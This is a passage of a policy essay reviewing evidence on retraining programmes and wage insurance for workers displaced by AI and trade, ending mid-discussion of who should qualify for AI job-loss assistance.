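Trade Adjustment Assistance mostly paid for vocational courses and left trainees to look for a job afterwards, so its mixed results don't settle whether other kinds of retraining can work. Other programmes give job-seekers a grant for a course of their choice, prepare them for jobs in one industry, or find the job before the training starts. Researchers have tested several of these with randomised trials, which use a lottery to decide who gets help so that the groups differ only by chance. But most of the trials enrolled low-income people, and few looked specifically at workers who had lost a steady job.

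### General training paid for by the government

Congress first funded retraining on a large scale in 1962, partly in response to automation. The programme had enrolled 1.9 million people by 1972, according to *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025). It typically trained men as machinists, mechanics and welders, and women as clerical workers.

Researchers ran a large randomised trial of a later programme, under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, in 16 places in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to Jacobs, the trial found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings, and the Heritage Foundation (2017) lists it under the heading "History of Failure". The original evaluation was a little more favourable. It found that over the first 30 months, women earned about 10 percent more than the control group and men about 5 percent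 more, while young people who had left school gained nothing. The trial tested only the part of the programme for poor people, not the part for displaced workers.

The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) replaced that programme in 1998, and the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) has governed most federal retraining since 2014. Both laws let some job-seekers spend a grant on a course they choose, once a caseworker approves them for training. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, by Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), reports a trial of WIA in 28 randomly chosen areas. From November 2011 to April 2013, the researchers assigned more than 34,000 job-seekers to three groups:

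| Group | Basic services, open to everyone | One-to-one help from staff | Training grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff help only | Yes | Yes | Not for 15 months |
| Basic | Yes | Not for 15 months | Not for 15 months |

Mathematica, the research firm that ran the trial, estimated that one-to-one help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person over the follow-up period, or 7 to 20 percent, depending on the source of the earnings data. Adding access to training grants did not significantly raise earnings further within 30 months.

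The economist Harry Holzer (2025) gives a reason to be careful with the second result in *Workforce Development in the US*, a review of the evidence. The group with grants trained only slightly more than the group without them, since people who were refused a grant could still pay for a course themselves or find other public money. Suppose 45 of every 100 people with access to grants train, compared with 40 of every 100 without it. If training raises a trainee's pay by 10 percent, the first group's average pay will be only about 0.5 percent higher, a difference that a trial could easily miss.

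Wilson (2019), in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA*, a post for an American group that campaigns for skills funding, argues that the trial reaches no conclusion about vocational training. That is fair about the courses themselves, but the trial still counts against the grants, because much of the money seems to have gone to people who would have trained without it. Fortson and colleagues add that the results might have been different in a stronger economy or with more funding.

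Studies that compare trainees with similar people who didn't train show more favourable results, but not for displaced workers. Holzer cites one by Heinrich and colleagues in 12 states and another by Andersson and colleagues in two states. Both found that WIA training raised disadvantaged adults' earnings by 11 to 16 percent, and displaced workers' earnings by less or not at all. Displaced workers are often older, and they start from a higher wage that is harder to regain.

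Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, found formal training in fewer than 5 percent of the roughly 23 million periods of participation in WIOA programmes they studied. Among participants with usable records, 45 percent returned to their old industry and 27 percent to their old occupation. They scored each person from −1 to 1, giving equal weight to the change in pay and to moving to less routine work. About 61 percent of trainees scored above zero, compared with 58 percent of other participants.

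Employer-linked training looks better on this measure. About 71 percent of apprentices and of people on courses customised for an employer scored above zero. However, short "job readiness" courses had the highest share, at 73 percent, and apprentices' pay improved no more on average than that of people who had no training. People who started on very low pay tend to score higher because they have the most room to improve. The score also covers only about 1 percent of the records, because local offices rarely reported occupations both before and after the programme, and it excludes people who left without finding work.

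### Community college courses

Displaced workers seem to gain more from courses at community colleges (public two-year colleges) than from WIA training. Holzer cites two matched comparisons of unemployed people, which found that enrolling raised earnings by 7 to 10 percent. One is by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, who had earlier measured displaced workers' losses in Pennsylvania. For someone whose pay has fallen by 20 percent, that gain would recover about a third of the loss.

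Much of the benefit depends on finishing. Holzer's review separates the value of a certificate from the value of the credits that a dropout takes away:

expected gain = chance of finishing × gain from the certificate + chance of dropping out × gain from the credits

In Florida, workforce certificates raised earnings by 20 to 30 percent compared with having only a high-school education, but only about 40 percent of students finished. If a certificate raises earnings by 25 percent and a dropout's credits raise them by 5 percent, enrolling raises earnings by 13 percent on average. With a completion rate of 60 percent, the average gain would be 17 percent, even if the course stayed the same. Students are less likely to finish when they get too little guidance or switch programmes too much, so advice before enrolment could be a cheap way to increase the average gain.

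Earnings gains also depend on the course and the college. Technical and healthcare qualifications tend to pay well, but nursing assistant certificates add little. Cellini and Turner found earnings gains of 10 to 15 percent for community college students and essentially none for students at for-profit colleges.

### What happened to trainees from AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Benjamin Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, examines whether public training helps people whose old jobs AI could do. It uses records of 1.9 million individual periods of training that WIOA funded between 2012 and 2024, and compares trainees with similar people who asked for help but received only job-search assistance. Before 2020, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,000 a quarter more than their matches. From 2022 to 2024, they earned about $3,000 more. The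 paper attributes the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and partly to more courses in skills that complement AI.

The first version of the study was less optimistic. Hyman and colleagues used 1.6 million spells through 2023 and reported that exposed workers gained an average of $1,470 a quarter over the whole period. Trainees who aimed for jobs that used AI heavily gained about $1,040, or 29 percent less. The revised abstract omits that gap and emphasises the rise over time and the many occupations whose workers can gain by moving to more exposed work. The first version estimated that 25 to 40 percent of occupations fit that description. In both versions, exposed workers gained mostly by moving away from AI.

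A gain of $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year, would be a raise of about 30 percent for trainees in the first version, who earned around $40,000 a year before training. That would match the best results from any American training programme. The estimate's credibility depends on the quality of the matching.

According to the first version, each trainee's match had left the programme in the same year and had come from the same broad occupation group, with a similar level of AI exposure. The match was also as close as possible in age, sex, education, location and use of public benefits. The economists did not match on earlier pay, yet the two groups had earned almost the same in the three quarters before the programme, which suggests that the matching captured much of what determines pay.

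Matching trainees with similar workers can't account for motivation or a caseworker's judgement. Hyman and colleagues treat caseworkers' decisions about who may train as partly random, which would make the comparison fairer. But the law requires caseworkers to approve people who can succeed in training. If they do this well, trainees would earn more than their matches even if the courses taught them nothing.

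The main analysis covered 108,215 matched training spells, far fewer than the full sample, because offices had recorded occupations for only 22 percent of spells and the analysis required earnings in all six quarters around the programme. Including people without work in some quarters made little difference to the results. Follow-up ended three quarters after the programme, so the study can't show whether the gain fades, as it did under TAA.

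In the first version, most of the gain came from the years when employers were shortest of staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate is worth more when firms have to hire people they would normally pass over. If that is the reason, the $3,000 gain is a poor forecast for a period when AI is reducing hiring. Most trainees also had low incomes. Karen Ni, one of the economists, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common exposed jobs in the sample were customer service, cashier and office clerk, and cautioned against applying the results to other workers. The claims handler, who earned $52,000, would probably find it harder to match her old pay.

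Training probably did help exposed workers in those years, but by less than the matched estimate. A trial could settle how much it helps. Many local offices run out of training money, so they could assign the last places by lottery.

### Training for one industry

Sector programmes have the best trial results in American retraining. They choose an industry that is hiring locally, find out what its employers want, and train people for those jobs. According to *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2020), successful programmes screen applicants before admitting them, teach both occupational skills and "soft" skills such as teamwork, and provide support services alongside the course.

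| Programme | Who took part in the trial | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas: information technology, New York | 1,143 low-income adults in two trials | About 15 percent higher, over 2 years in one trial and 10 years in the other |
| WorkAdvance: several industries, four providers including Per Scholas | 2,564 low-income adults | In year seven, 14 percent higher at Per Scholas and no significant average gain at the other three |
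| Project QUEST: healthcare, Texas community colleges | About 400 adults, mostly women | Around $5,000 a year higher after nine years, with gains lasting up to 11 |
| Year Up: IT and finance, eight cities | 2,544 people aged 18 to 24 | 30 percent ($8,251) higher in year seven |

The Per Scholas and Year Up results come from Social Programs That Work, a site that reviews randomised trials. *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years*, by MDRC, the research organisation that ran the trial, provides the seventh-year WorkAdvance results. The gains lasted unusually long. Under TAA the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, while the Per Scholas trial with the longest follow-up still shows higher average earnings over ten years.

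Screening doesn't bias these results, because the lottery took place among people who had already passed. But it does limit whom the results apply to. Suppose a programme accepts 25 of every 100 applicants and raises their pay by 15 percent. Nobody knows what it would do for the other 75, and the providers rejected those people because they expected them to struggle.

### Would sector programmes work on a larger scale?

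WorkAdvance tested whether other providers could repeat Per Scholas's success, and mostly they could not. According to the foundation Arnold Ventures, by the sixth year the Per Scholas group earned $38,404 and its control group $32,122, but the gains at the other providers were smaller and could have been due to chance. Two of those providers did raise the share of people earning at least $40,000 in the seventh year.

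Earlier attempts to spread good programmes have also disappointed. Holzer notes that when others copied the Center for Employment Training in the 1990s, they did not reproduce its promising results. In a later federal project that tested ten career programmes, only Year Up produced lasting earnings gains. Year Up is the best evidence that a good programme can spread, because Social Programs That Work reports its 30 percent gain across eight sites. But its students are 18 to 24 and can spend a full year in the programme, which few 45-year-olds with a mortgage could do.

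Successful programmes are hard to expand partly because much of their value comes from things that are hard to copy, such as a provider's relationships with local employers and its skill in choosing applicants. The number of jobs also limits expansion. If hospitals in a city hire 50 technicians a year and would have filled every post anyway, a programme that trains 20 people for those posts changes who gets the jobs but not how many there are. A trial would record the gain to the 20 graduates and miss the loss to the 20 people who would otherwise have been hired. If the hospitals had been leaving posts empty, the graduates would gain without taking jobs from other applicants. Expanding a programme from 20 places to 200 makes it much more likely that graduates will displace other applicants.

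AI could also make a well-chosen industry a bad choice within a few years. Per Scholas trains people for IT support and similar work, much of which AI can now do. The people in its trials started training more than a decade ago, when a computer repair course led to work in a growing field.

Even a programme that works may not restore a displaced worker's old pay. Per Scholas raised participants' earnings from about $32,000 to $38,000 a year. At $38,000, the claims handler would still earn $14,000 less than before.

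### A job first, then the training

In Singapore's Career Conversion Programmes, a company hires a job-seeker and then trains her for the new role, while the government pays much of her salary. Unlike a firm that is dismissing her, the new employer expects her to stay and use what she learns. She earns a wage while she learns and doesn't have to guess which course employers will value.

*Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, covers more than 17,900 people who joined the programme between 2017 and 2022. It compares their wage changes with those of non-participants matched by age, sex, industry, firm size and earnings history. Participants' wages were 2.5 percent higher in the year they started, and 5.8 to 6.5 percent higher in each of the next four years. After two years, 90.3 percent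 of participants were still in work, compared with 86.6 percent of similar people who had started new jobs at about the same time.

Workers aged 40 and over gained 8.8 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for younger ones. Older people usually gain less from retraining. The ministry thinks the more generous subsidy for older workers, now up to 90 percent of salary, encouraged firms to hire people who had been stuck in jobs with poor prospects.

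These estimates probably overstate the programme's benefits. Employers chose the participants, presumably for qualities that don't appear in the records. The study also left out anyone with less than three months of employment records at the new company, which excludes some failed placements. And the comparison group for wages wasn't limited to people who had just changed or lost jobs, so the figures don't show how much a laid-off worker would gain.

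The evaluation doesn't compare the gains with the cost. Suppose a 45-year-old earns S$6,000 a month and the government pays 90 percent of her salary for six months, or S$32,400. If the programme raises her wage by 8.8 percent, she gains about S$6,300 a year, so her gains would take a little over five years to match the spending. Much of that spending is a transfer to the employer rather than a cost to society, because she does some useful work while training. But if the firm would have hired and trained her anyway, the subsidy produced no additional hiring or training.

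### Sweden's help during the notice period

Swedish employers and unions have run job security councils since the 1970s. Employers covered by a collective agreement contribute a small share of their payroll, and the councils help workers those employers lay off. Help often starts during the notice period. An adviser helps each worker plan and search for a job, and the council may pay for a short course.

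In a doctoral thesis at Uppsala University (2017), Josefine Andersson studied blue-collar workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs. She compared those who had worked for their employer just long enough to qualify for the councils' help with those who had narrowly missed the limit. The help didn't make unemployment less likely or shorter, or raise income, though the next job lasted longer. Both groups had been with their employers only a short time, and such workers usually recover well without help, so the results give little indication of how the help would affect a claims handler with twenty years' service.

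In 2022 Sweden added a study grant for people in mid-career, whether or not they have lost a job. It replaces up to 80 percent of pay, below a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. Applicants must have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years. The grant addresses lost income, which training accounts do not cover. Public colleges in Sweden charge no tuition, so if the grant replaced 80 percent of the $6,000 in income that the worker gave up, her cost for the $10,000 course would fall to $1,200. With a 50 percent chance of using the skill, she would expect to gain $6,000.

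The first students started in 2023, so it is too early to know whether any rise in earnings will last. Much of the grant money may also go to courses people would have taken anyway, because people with secure jobs can use it. A fair evaluation would need a comparison group, such as the people who applied after a year's money had run out.

### What the better programmes have in common

The programmes with the strongest results train people for a specific job, chosen in advance by a firm that has already hired them or by a provider that knows what local firms want. The WIA grants left that choice mostly to job-seekers, who know least about what local firms want. This would also explain why so few TAA trainees found work in the occupation they trained for.

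The same programmes also choose their trainees. Per Scholas tests applicants and Singapore's employers interview them, so it is hard to tell how much of the programmes' success comes from training rather than selection, and how well they would serve everyone who loses a job. In the trials, selected people gained from sector training. No trial has compared the same course with and without screening, or with and without links to employers, so how much each feature contributes can only be guessed.

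Personal advice raised earnings at low cost in the WIA trial, which tested it separately on ordinary job-seekers in randomly chosen areas. The Swedish result is a reason not to expect the same gain everywhere, since workers who narrowly missed the councils' help could still use the public employment service. Even so, advice is the easiest of these measures to expand quickly, because providers don't have to predict which skills will last.

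An employer's commitment to hire gives workers some protection against learning skills that soon go out of date. A firm that hires a worker before training her loses money if AI takes over the role six months later, so it has a reason to consider whether the job will last, unlike a college that has already collected its fees. This protection weakens as the wage subsidy grows, because a firm that pays only 10 percent of a salary loses little if the job disappears when the subsidy ends.

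## Does wage insurance help displaced workers more than retraining?

Wage insurance temporarily replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses when she moves to a worse-paid job. The money goes to her, unlike Singapore's salary subsidy, which goes to the firm that hires and trains her. She doesn't have to take a course or guess which skills employers will want.

The permanent version of TAA's wage insurance, for workers aged 50 and over, began in 2009. It paid up to half of the gap between a worker's old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Both dollar limits were slightly higher at first. More than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600 each. Private insurers don't sell this kind of cover, probably because the people most likely to lose their jobs would be the most eager to buy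 it.

### How the payment changes a job search

Suppose a 52-year-old supervisor in the claims department earned $60,000 before she lost her job, and a smaller firm offers her $44,000. The gap is $16,000, so wage insurance pays her half of that, $8,000 a year, on top of her wage:

income while the payments last = new pay + ½ × (old pay − new pay)

That comes to $52,000. Two full years of payments would total $16,000, but the American limit would stop them at $10,000, after 15 months. The same rules would treat other offers like this:

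| Offer | Payments in total | Income in the first year | Average yearly income over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36,000 | $10,000 | $46,000 | $38,000 |
| $44,000 | $10,000 | $52,000 | $46,000 |
| $50,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 | $52,000 |
| $52,000 | None | $52,000 | $52,000 |

Suppose she will turn down any job that would bring in less than $45,000 a year on average over the next five years. She would refuse the $44,000 job without wage insurance but accept it with the insurance. Wage insurance lowers her reservation wage, the lowest wage she will accept, from $45,000 to a little over $43,000. The drop is slightly less than the full $2,000 because her next offer might also come with payments, which makes holding out slightly more attractive.

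Wage insurance also gives her more reason to look for work. If she is living on unemployment benefits of $20,000 a year, the $44,000 job raises her first-year income by $24,000 without wage insurance and by $32,000 with it. Each application is worth a third more to her, so she should be willing to send more of them.

Older workers may need the push to accept a lower-paid job more than others do. Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan suggest in *Targeted wage support for older unemployed workers* (2017) that they may treat their old wage as a sign of what they are worth now. If that wage partly reflected twenty years at one firm, no other employer will match it, and a worker who holds out for it can be unemployed for a long time.

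### Workers just over and just under 50

The age limit made it possible to measure the American scheme's effect. People who lose their jobs at 49 and at 50 are much alike, but only the older ones could claim wage insurance straight away. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) looked for a sudden jump in employment and earnings at age 50. They left out people who turned 50 soon after the layoff, because those workers soon became eligible too.

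A complication is that the rules for disability benefits also loosen at 50, which makes it easier to stop working. To find out what happens at 50 without wage insurance, the economists used workers whose TAA petitions the Labor Department had denied. Their data cover 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms, 28,000 of them with approved petitions and 48,500 with denied ones. Two years after the layoff, employment was 8.8 percentage points higher for approved workers just over 50 than for those just under it. Among denied workers it was 7.7 points lower. The effect of wage insurance is the difference between the two jumps:

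8.8 − (−7.7) = 16.5 percentage points

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the gain shrank to close to zero by the end of the fourth. Over the four years, workers just too young to qualify earned $68,630, and eligible workers earned $18,260 more, a gain of about 27 percent before counting the wage insurance payments.

More than half of the estimated benefit is a loss that approved workers are assumed to have avoided. A graph in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) shows that approved workers just over 50 ended up about $10,000 ahead of those just under 50, while denied workers just over 50 ended up about $14,000 behind their counterparts just under 50. The $18,260 estimate comes from a separate regression, so the two figures don't add up to it exactly.

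That assumption could be wrong because approved workers could also get TAA's training and income support, which might have made them less likely than denied workers to turn to disability benefits even without wage insurance. Hyman and colleagues checked this at 55, when the disability rules loosen again but wage insurance doesn't change. Employment among approved workers fell at 55 by about as much as it fell among denied workers at 50, which is good evidence for the correction. The $10,000 figure, which uses approved workers alone, could still serve as a cautious lower estimate of the gain.

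In an earlier survey, only 53 percent of eligible workers had heard of the scheme. The main results come from the half of approved petitions where a statistical model predicted that many workers would claim. When the economists tightened or loosened this restriction, the estimated gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000.

Eligible workers earned more mostly because they went back to work sooner. Workers just under 50, who were not eligible, spent almost 18 months out of work after the layoff, and eligible workers spent about three months less. The extra time in work explains about two-thirds of the extra earnings. The rest came from higher pay while working, mainly in the fourth year.

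The economists built a model of job search to check whether effects this large were plausible. It predicts that wage insurance shortens time out of work by about six to eight weeks, which is roughly half of what they measured but within the margin of error. The payments are modest and many workers didn't know about them, so the true effect may well be closer to the model's figure.

### Does the programme pay for itself?

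The government pays for wage insurance, but it also collects more tax and pays less in unemployment benefits when people return to work sooner. Hyman and colleagues estimate the amounts for each eligible worker, whether or not she claims:

| Item | Amount per eligible worker |
|---|---|
| Wage insurance payments | $2,970 |
| Running costs | $149 |
| Lower unemployment benefits and higher tax | $10,818 |
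| Net saving to the government | about $7,700 |

The first figure is the average payment of $5,600 multiplied by the 53 percent of workers who knew about the scheme. It is probably too high, because many workers who knew about the scheme never claimed. The savings estimate is also conservative in some ways, because it leaves out lower spending on disability benefits and TAA training, as well as any extra tax revenue after the fourth year.

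The saving on unemployment benefits may not carry over to other workers, though. It accounts for slightly more than half of the $10,818, and the economists counted about $5,000 for each quarter that a worker spent in a job instead of out of one. That is reasonable under TAA, which extends benefits. But ordinary benefits usually run out after six months, so the government saves nothing on them if a worker finds a job after 15 months instead of 18. Many unemployed people also draw no benefits. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that American claims in 2026 have not risen with unemployment.

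Even with no saving on benefits, the extra tax would cover the cost. If the earnings gain were also only $10,000, the government would spend about $3,100 and collect about $2,700 at the tax rates the economists assume, 19.3 percent for income tax and 7.65 percent for payroll tax. A net cost of about $400 would still be very good value for a $10,000 gain in earnings.

The calculation also assumes that wage insurance has no effect on anyone else. That was a fair assumption for the American scheme, because fewer than 0.3 percent of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible, but it would not be for a national scheme.

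### Weaker results in Canada and Germany

Canada tested a more generous version in the mid-1990s. The Earnings Supplement Project enrolled 8,144 people in five cities who had lost jobs they had held for at least three years. It offered half of them, chosen by lottery, 75 percent of the gap in pay, up to $250 a week. Voyer (2010), who led the organisation that ran the trial, describes the results in *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*.

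The offer of wage insurance raised the share of people who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But after 15 months, average earnings were 4.6 percent lower in the group that received the offer than in the control group. The scheme hardly reduced spending on unemployment benefits, so it cost the government a net $1,340 per person offered it, before counting the tax on that money.

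To qualify, people in the group had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and six in ten did not. Only two in ten received any payment, but those who did got an average of $8,705. Voyer concludes that a scheme like this does little to speed up the return to work but is a good way to compensate people for lost pay.

The participants' accounts match only half of the theory. In group discussions during their job search, they said the offer didn't make them look harder but did lead them to consider entry-level jobs they would otherwise have ignored.

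Germany's Entgeltsicherung ("pay protection") scheme ran from 2003 to 2011 for unemployed people aged 50 and over who took lower-paid jobs. It covered half of their loss in take-home pay in the first year and 30 percent in the second. Someone whose gross pay fell from €4,000 to €3,500 a month got €111 a month in the first year. Workers had to apply before they started the new job and have at least 120 days of unemployment benefit left.

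In October 2011, van den Berg, Homrighausen and Stephan (2016), in *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers*, sent a brochure about the scheme to 2,600 randomly chosen men who were eligible for it. They compared these men with about 20,000 others who were also eligible. The brochure raised the share who knew about the scheme by about 20 percentage points, but its effects varied with age:

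| Age | Effect on claiming | Effect on finding work |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 54 | 2 points higher | 5 points lower after three months, no different after 15 |
| 55 to 59 | 3 points higher | 4 points higher after 15 months |
| 60 to 64 | None | None |

For the youngest group, the extra payments seem to have gone to men who would have taken the same jobs anyway. The gain for men aged 55 to 59 is more encouraging, but it showed up clearly only in 2012, after the scheme had closed to new claimants, and may be partly chance. The trial tested a brochure rather than the scheme itself, and the men had only three months left to find a job and claim.

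Hyman and colleagues think the schemes' rules explain why the Canadian and German results were weaker. More than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks, so Canada's 26-week deadline would have excluded them. The history of the American scheme supports this. Its pilot, which began in 2002, had the same deadline and few people used it. Take-up rose markedly after the deadline ended in 2009.

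The deadline explains low take-up better than it explains lower earnings. Canada's lottery is also a more reliable test than the American comparison, which relies on denied workers to correct for disability benefits. I expect a scheme with looser rules to do better than Canada's, but the American estimate is probably near the top of the plausible range.

### Worse jobs and no new skills

The fall in Canadian earnings is the best evidence for the common worry that wage insurance pushes people into worse jobs. Voyer thinks the supplement may have led a few people to take lower-paid work than they would otherwise have accepted. If that work doesn't lead to better pay, they will still earn less when the payments stop.

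The American study found no sign of this. Eligible workers' first jobs paid about as much as those of workers just under 50, at firms of similar size and age, and their pay grew at a similar rate. A likely reason is that employers offer less to people who have been out of work for longer. The study's model assumes that offers fall by about 2.4 percent each quarter, so the supervisor's $44,000 offer would shrink to about $42,000 if she waited six months. Workers who accept lower pay but start sooner can therefore end up earning the same.

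This evidence is weaker than it looks for pay itself. Eligible workers earned an estimated $338 more in their first full quarter of work, on a base of $7,929, but the margin of error includes a fall of about 11 percent. The result for employer quality is more precise and rules out a shift to firms whose typical pay was more than about 3 percent lower.

Wage insurance also doesn't teach skills directly, and it didn't lead more people to change industry, as its supporters had hoped. They expected the payments to make up for low starting pay while people learned on the job in growing industries. About 63 percent of workers had changed industry within three years, and eligibility made no difference to that share. So the gain in the American study came from time in work, and there is no reason to expect it to grow later, as the return to a good course might.

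A long retraining course is less valuable if skills go out of date quickly, because workers have little time to benefit from it. But if AI keeps reducing the value of a displaced worker's remaining skills, wage insurance that ends after two years only delays the loss of income.

### Would it work for a 30-year-old?

The American estimate applies to people who lost their jobs at about 50. Hyman and colleagues suggest that younger workers might respond differently because they have more years to benefit from moving into a new industry. They might use wage insurance to make that move, although the 50-year-olds in the study didn't.

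Younger workers also have more to lose from a poor choice. Suppose a worker who takes the $44,000 job now misses one that pays $50,000, and the $6,000 annual gap lasts until retirement at 65. Before discounting, the lost pay totals $90,000 for a 50-year-old and $210,000 for a 30-year-old, while the $10,000 payment is the same for both.

The German results are another reason for caution, since the brochure's effect changed with age, even within a ten-year range. Canada's scheme was also open to younger workers, and its effects were small. There is no good evidence that the American results would hold for 30-year-olds.

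### What happens when everyone can claim

In a large scheme, some of the gain could come at the expense of other job-seekers. If the supervisor takes the $44,000 job three months sooner, somebody else may not get it. On the American figures, the government would still break even if about 70 percent of the gain came at other people's expense, assuming that each of them cost the treasury as much as she saved it. But even a smaller share would reduce the benefit to workers as a group.

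Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post by the same three economists, warns that firms could also offer lower pay if they knew that many applicants would receive a subsidy. If the smaller firm lowered its offer to the supervisor from $44,000 to $42,000, the government would cover half of the cut by raising her payment from $8,000 to $9,000, and her income would fall by only $1,000. Employers had little chance to do this under the American scheme, because they didn't know who was eligible and the payments went directly to workers. Employers would find it much easier if everyone who lost a job could claim, as might happen under a broad plan such as Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

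Wage insurance can also fail because there are too few jobs, as Voyer argues about Canada, where most people never found a job in time to qualify. In the American study, however, the effect was no smaller in counties with high unemployment, and most of the workers studied were looking for jobs in the slow recovery after 2009. This is reasonable evidence that wage insurance can still work in an ordinary recession.

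Wage insurance doesn't help people who don't find work. About 80 percent of the Americans just under 50 found some job within four years, and wage insurance didn't raise that share. If AI removes an occupation from many employers at once, more people could end up without work, and they would need income support or a new skill.

### Older workers who trained and older workers who didn't

Everyone with an approved petition could take TAA's training and income support, so the $18,260 measures the effect of adding wage insurance as a second option. Some workers who would have trained went back to work instead, and did better over four years than they would have otherwise. None of the American results compare wage insurance with no help.

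Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, come closest to directly comparing wage insurance with retraining. They followed 2,030 Virginia workers in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). About half were 45 to 49 when they lost their jobs, and the rest were 50 to 54. The two groups had earned almost the same before the layoff. About 30 percent of the older workers received wage insurance, compared with 5 percent of the younger ones, some of whom turned 50 in time to claim it. The great majority of the younger workers used TAA's training.

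For the first three years, the older workers were more likely to have a job, so their earnings were slightly higher. After that, employment in the two groups was about equal, and the older workers earned slightly less than the younger workers relative to their old pay.

The later gap could mean that training pays off more in the long run, or it could just reflect age, because earnings after a layoff fall as people get older, with or without wage insurance. The economists made this criticism themselves in the 2024 study. Comparing people in their late forties with people in their early fifties therefore understates what wage insurance does. The Virginia data also leave out anyone who was eligible for TAA but used no government service, probably including people who quickly found good jobs.

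Wage insurance is much cheaper than training. It cost less than $3,200 per eligible worker, while a typical TAA trainee cost more than $20,000 a year in fees and income support. Hyman's earlier study estimated that TAA training produced about $2.70 in benefits for each dollar of net public cost, which is good for adult training. But that estimate depends on a $50,000 gain from TAA approval, which seems too large. Wage insurance had a negative net cost, and even under the harsher assumptions the net cost was only a few hundred dollars.

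Wage insurance is probably a better use of public money than a long course for workers of about 50, mainly because it gets them back to work months earlier and doesn't depend on a forecast of which skills will last. It hasn't been shown to raise their earnings for longer than a course would. It is unclear which is better for younger workers, though their longer careers favour training. Voyer similarly would offer a wage supplement to workers whose old pay reflected seniority or skills that other employers don't need, and to older workers for whom retraining makes little sense. He suggests retraining for people with solid basic skills and several years of work ahead.

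The supervisor might be able to combine wage insurance with retraining. Under the American rules, someone who worked at least 20 hours a week while taking approved training could receive wage insurance. That would let her earn a wage and test whether a new occupation suited her before relying on it, but neither American study measured how well the combination worked.

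## Who should qualify for help with AI job loss, and when should it start?

American wage insurance covered only people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, so a claims supervisor replaced by software could not have received it. A programme for AI job losses needs its own rule about who qualifies. It also needs a way to grow quickly if layoffs rise, because Congress can take months to act.

### Why AI's part in a layoff is hard to prove

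Imports leave records that an investigator can check, and even so TAA's investigators differed widely in how many petitions they approved.

AI's role in a job loss is harder to trace. Suppose a call centre employs 100 agents. In one year, software starts handling 20 percent of the calls, and the centre loses a client that accounts for 20 percent of the remaining calls. The calls that are left need only 64 agents. The owner needs enough work for at least 70 to cover the rent, so the centre closes and all 100 agents lose their jobs. If only one of these had happened, the centre would have stayed open with 80 agents.

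Without the software, 80 of the 100 would still have jobs, but nobody can tell which 80. The same would be true if the firm had kept the client. If the law required AI to be the main cause, all 100 could be turned away, because losing the client contributed equally. If AI only had to contribute, the looser test House Democrats want for trade-related job losses, all 100 would qualify, but so would many people laid off by any firm that had recently bought AI software.

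The software may also belong to another company. If a call centre lost a client because the client's own chatbot now answers its customers, the call centre's records would show only a lost contract.

Often there is no layoff to investigate. If 30 of the centre's 100 agents quit in a year, the owner can cut the staff to 70 by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone. Similarly, more of the New York businesses reported cutting back on hiring than laying people off.

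Employers may overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs. A firm with falling sales may blame AI to look modern instead of weak, while a firm worried about its reputation may not mention AI. New York State added a checkbox for automation to its mandatory layoff notice in March 2025, and none of the hundreds of employers that filed notices in the first few months ticked it. Employers' answers would also depend on who paid for the help, since they would have little reason to deny AI's role if taxpayers paid but a strong reason if they had to pay themselves.

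Researchers with payroll data also disagree about the cause. *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an economist's essay in The Argument, points out that young workers in jobs exposed to AI began losing ground immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Few companies knew how to use it then, so something else may explain at least the start of the decline.

Requiring people to say why they lost their jobs can hurt those who qualify for help. In 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover. Several states asked about COVID-19 only on the first claim, but that autumn the Labor Department told them they needed a reason for every week of unemployment. States had to go back to everyone they had paid that year. They treated anyone who did not reply as overpaid, even if the notice never arrived, according to Evermore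 (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights. Pandemic job losses were usually easier to identify than job losses caused by AI.

### Three rules and the mistakes they make

A government could require proof that AI caused the layoff, list the occupations it thinks AI threatens, or help every displaced worker. Suppose 1,000 people in a city lose steady jobs in a year, 200 of them because of AI. Of those 200, 100 were call-centre agents. The other 100 were bookkeepers, translators and other workers, a few at each of many firms.

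Suppose investigators recognise 70 percent of the AI cases and wrongly accept 10 percent of the others. The official list includes call-centre agents, and so covers all 100 of them, along with 20 of the other AI cases. It also covers 150 people in listed occupations who lost their jobs for other reasons, such as the telephone staff of a bankrupt travel company. If help costs $10,000 a person, the three rules compare like this:

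| Rule | Displaced by AI and helped | Displaced by AI and missed | Displaced by something else and helped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of cause | 140 | 60 | 80 | $2.2 million |
| Listed occupations | 120 | 80 | 150 | $2.7 million |
| All displaced workers | 200 | 0 | 800 | $10 million |

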